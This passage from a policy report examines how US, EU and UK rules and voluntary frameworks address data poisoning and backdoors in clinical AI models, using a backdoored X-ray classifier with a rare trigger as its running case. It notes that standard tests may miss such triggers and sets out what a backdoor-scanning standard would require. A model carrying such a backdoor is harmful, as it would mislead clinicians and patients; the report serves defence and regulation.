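The draft also suggests ways to prevent poisoning, such as authenticating the data, looking for anomalies and checking hashes. It suggests differential privacy too, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model. That limit weakens as the number of poisoned examples grows. The company can choose other controls instead.

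Some of the draft's general advice on accuracy testing could also expose poisoning. The draft recommends hiding the test data from the model's developers and reporting results by age, sex, clinical site and imaging equipment. This breakdown might reveal an attack on one patient group or a model that relies on scanner noise. But the draft recommends testing enough patients in a group to give a statistically reliable result only if the company makes a specific claim about that group.

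The FDA has not yet finalised this advice. The agency put it on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. It has since made the advice a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI, which writes text or creates images. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to evaluate devices that use it and monitor them after sale.

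Even the final version will not be legally binding, but FDA reviewers already seem to be using the draft's ideas. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a large increase in security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some of the questions are about products that do not connect to the internet.

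A separate US law on device cybersecurity is binding and has applied since March 2023 to new submissions for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must have a plan for dealing with security flaws, follow secure development processes and provide a software bill of materials. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to comply and recommends code analysis, fuzz testing and penetration testing. Under the guidance, companies should report how independent the testers were from the developers, and in some cases may need an outside tester.

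This guidance covers AI devices and software from third parties, so a company that builds a product on a downloaded model should assess the risks. But the recommended tests look for flaws in software, not errors a model has learned, so Tamang's backdoored X-ray classifier could pass all of them. The required bill of materials lists software components and need not name the training data.

### US rules for models used inside hospitals

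The FDA wrote both documents for companies that submit products for review. A hospital that fine-tunes an X-ray model for its own patients and does not sell it would not normally make a submission. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has called on Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants these models regulated, but not as commercial devices.

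US law does not treat all clinical software as a medical device. It excludes certain programs that advise clinicians, if the clinician can review the basis for the advice and the program does not analyse medical images. Some language models may therefore be outside the FDA's authority even if a company sells them.

A different federal rule, HTI-1 (2024), covers predictive models in electronic health records. It requires suppliers of certified record systems to describe each model they provide, including its training data, its accuracy and how they tested it on outside data. They must also assess risks such as poor security. The rule does not mention poisoning or specify a security test, and suppliers do not have the full duty to describe models that the hospital obtained elsewhere. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirement for these descriptions, so a hospital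 should check whether the requirement still applies.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns cyber defence. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026), it tells federal agencies to make security tools, including some advanced AI models, easier to obtain for rural hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. As Tamang points out, the order does not name data poisoning or model manipulation. It might help a rural hospital find a flaw in its network, but it does not require anyone to check the hospital's X-ray model.

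### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the most direct legal requirement. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against attacks, including "data poisoning" of the training set and "model poisoning" of pre-trained components. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks. Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing. Article 15 does not set out a test or a passing score, but a provider could hardly claim to detect poisoning without checking for it.

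An AI medical device is generally high-risk if EU device law requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. Under the Act, the notified body can examine the training data and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its weights. With the data and weights, it could run the data searches and model scans described earlier, but the Act does not require it to.

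These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage of patients, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so an X-ray classifier installed in 2027 could stay in use for years without meeting Article 15.

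It is less clear whether Article 15 covers a model that a hospital adapts itself. Under certain conditions, EU device law lets hospitals make devices for their own use without assessment by a notified body. Since the Act ties a device's high-risk status to that assessment, a hospital could argue that its model is exempt. But a hospital that substantially modifies a product already classed as high-risk can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must normally agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs, but the Act exempts most free, open-source components. A hospital that downloads an open-source X-ray model may therefore be unable to compel anyone to answer questions about it.

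The UK has no comparable law. Its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but it covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. It mentions data poisoning, and tells developers to test models before release and users to test systems before deployment, preferably with independent testers. It also says that anyone who plans to use a released model should rerun its evaluations. A hospital would therefore repeat the developer's tests on its downloaded copy, but a model poisoned to misbehave only in response to a rare trigger would probably pass them.

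### Voluntary frameworks

In November 2025, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's cybersecurity group, a coalition of more than 400 US health care organisations, published guidance that identifies model poisoning as a threat. Tamang reports that the guidance calls for specific incident response plans and for AI devices with security built in from the start.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It mentions data poisoning, and its "measure" function includes evaluating a system's security. It also recommends monitoring pre-trained models from outside suppliers. An organisation that follows the framework still has to decide which test to use, what result counts as a pass, and who runs the test.

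MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Tamang matches the white-square attack to three of its entries: poisoning training data (AML.T0020), eroding a dataset's integrity (AML.T0059) and backdooring a model (AML.T0018). Hospitals and suppliers can use these codes to describe an incident in the same terms, but the codes do not indicate how many backdoors a scanner should catch. Tamang also notes that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, gives organisations a policy structure but no technical evidence that a model is sound.

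The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Names poisoning? | Calls for a test? | Who must act? | Covers a model the hospital downloads and adapts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Yes | Recommends fuzz and penetration tests | Manufacturer | Not normally |
| FDA device cybersecurity guidance | Not in its testing advice | Recommends software security tests | Manufacturer | Not normally |
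| HTI-1 transparency rule | No | No security test | Record supplier | Not fully |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | Federal agencies | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Requires detection measures where appropriate, but no set test | Provider | Unclear |
| UK code of practice | Yes | Security testing, but no set backdoor test | Developers and users | Yes, but voluntary |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council guidance | Yes | Calls for defences | Health care organisations and device makers | Yes, but voluntary |
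| NIST framework | Yes | Recommends security evaluation, but no set test | Any organisation that adopts it | Yes, but voluntary |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | No | Nobody | Only as a reference |

### Whether privacy law hides poisoning

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws make poisoning harder to trace. In their hypothetical fake-patient attack, each visit looks genuine, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many patients' records. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restrict such comparisons. Abtahi and colleagues say most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. They acknowledge that both laws contain exceptions and call the difficulties "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

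An exception in HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records without patients' permission for "health care operations", which include audits and quality improvement. The hospital could therefore search its training images for a suspicious mark or compare missed cancers across scanners. HIPAA also requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, and those logs could show who changed a label.

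Sharing records with other hospitals is harder. HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data, but the standard way of de-identifying records removes exact dates. An investigator might need those dates to match altered images to one technician's shifts. A "limited data set" can keep them, and hospitals may share it for research or health care operations under a written agreement. Researchers can also use identifiable records if a review board waives the need for patients' permission.

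The GDPR prohibits using health data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include managing health services, scientific research and ensuring that medical devices are safe, though many depend on further EU or national law. Article 22, which Abtahi and colleagues also cite as a limit on automated pattern analysis, covers only decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. It would probably apply to automatically refusing to see a suspected fake patient, but not normally to flagging a training image for a radiologist to check.

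A more practical problem may be the GDPR's rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. A developer that deletes its training images after finishing a model also deletes any evidence of poisoning they contain. It could keep the hashes and editing logs, but these would not let anyone search the images for a trigger.

The EU could address some of these problems in its detailed rules for the European Health Data Space, which the European Commission must adopt by March 2027. The Space is a planned system for using health data across the 27 member states, which have about 450 million people. Abtahi and colleagues propose extending its required checks for biased data to cover deliberate tampering, and comparing results between countries to look for poisoning.

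### What hospitals check and could ask for

Survey data suggest that many US hospitals do not yet carry out even basic checks. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias. Neither is a test for backdoors, and no published survey appears to cover whether hospitals check models for tampering.

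A hospital buying a model can ask for more than the law requires. Its contract could include:

- signed weights, and notice before every update
- the name and version of the base model and each training dataset, with a record of who could edit them
- accuracy results by patient group, clinical site and scanner, using data that the developer did not label
- the results of any backdoor scan, with the scanner's false positive rate on similar clinical models
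- permission to scan the weights, keep old versions and share suspicious findings with other hospitals

The last item matters because, as Abtahi and colleagues note, contracts can prevent a close investigation of a commercial model, and a supplier has reasons to conceal a compromise. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, so hospitals might do better by negotiating as a group. A hospital that downloads a free open-weight model usually has no supplier to negotiate with, so it has to do the checks itself or pay someone else to.

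### What a required test would need

There is no agreed standard for passing a backdoor scan, so a regulator could not simply order every supplier to run one. A standard would have to specify which kinds of trigger the scanner must find, how often it must find them and how many clean models it may wrongly flag. Otherwise a supplier could choose a scanner that finds only white-square triggers and report that its model had passed.

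There also appears to be no accreditation scheme for testing clinical models for backdoors. Notified bodies already assess medical devices in the EU, but someone would have to show that they can run these tests competently. An accredited tester would need access to the model's weights and enough independence to report an unwelcome result.

The standard and the accreditation would both need a library of clinical models, some clean and some with known backdoors. By the rule of three, a scanner that flags none of 60 clean models probably has a false positive rate below 5%. Testing its detection rate to the same precision would take 60 poisoned models for each kind of trigger. With five kinds of trigger and four clinical tasks, the library would need 240 clean and 1,200 poisoned models. If each took 10 hours to train, 20 machines could produce them all in about a month. That is too much work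 for most hospitals, but a government agency could easily do it, since TrojAI's staff made far more non-medical models. The agency would also need suitable patient data and, like TrojAI, would have to keep some of the models secret.
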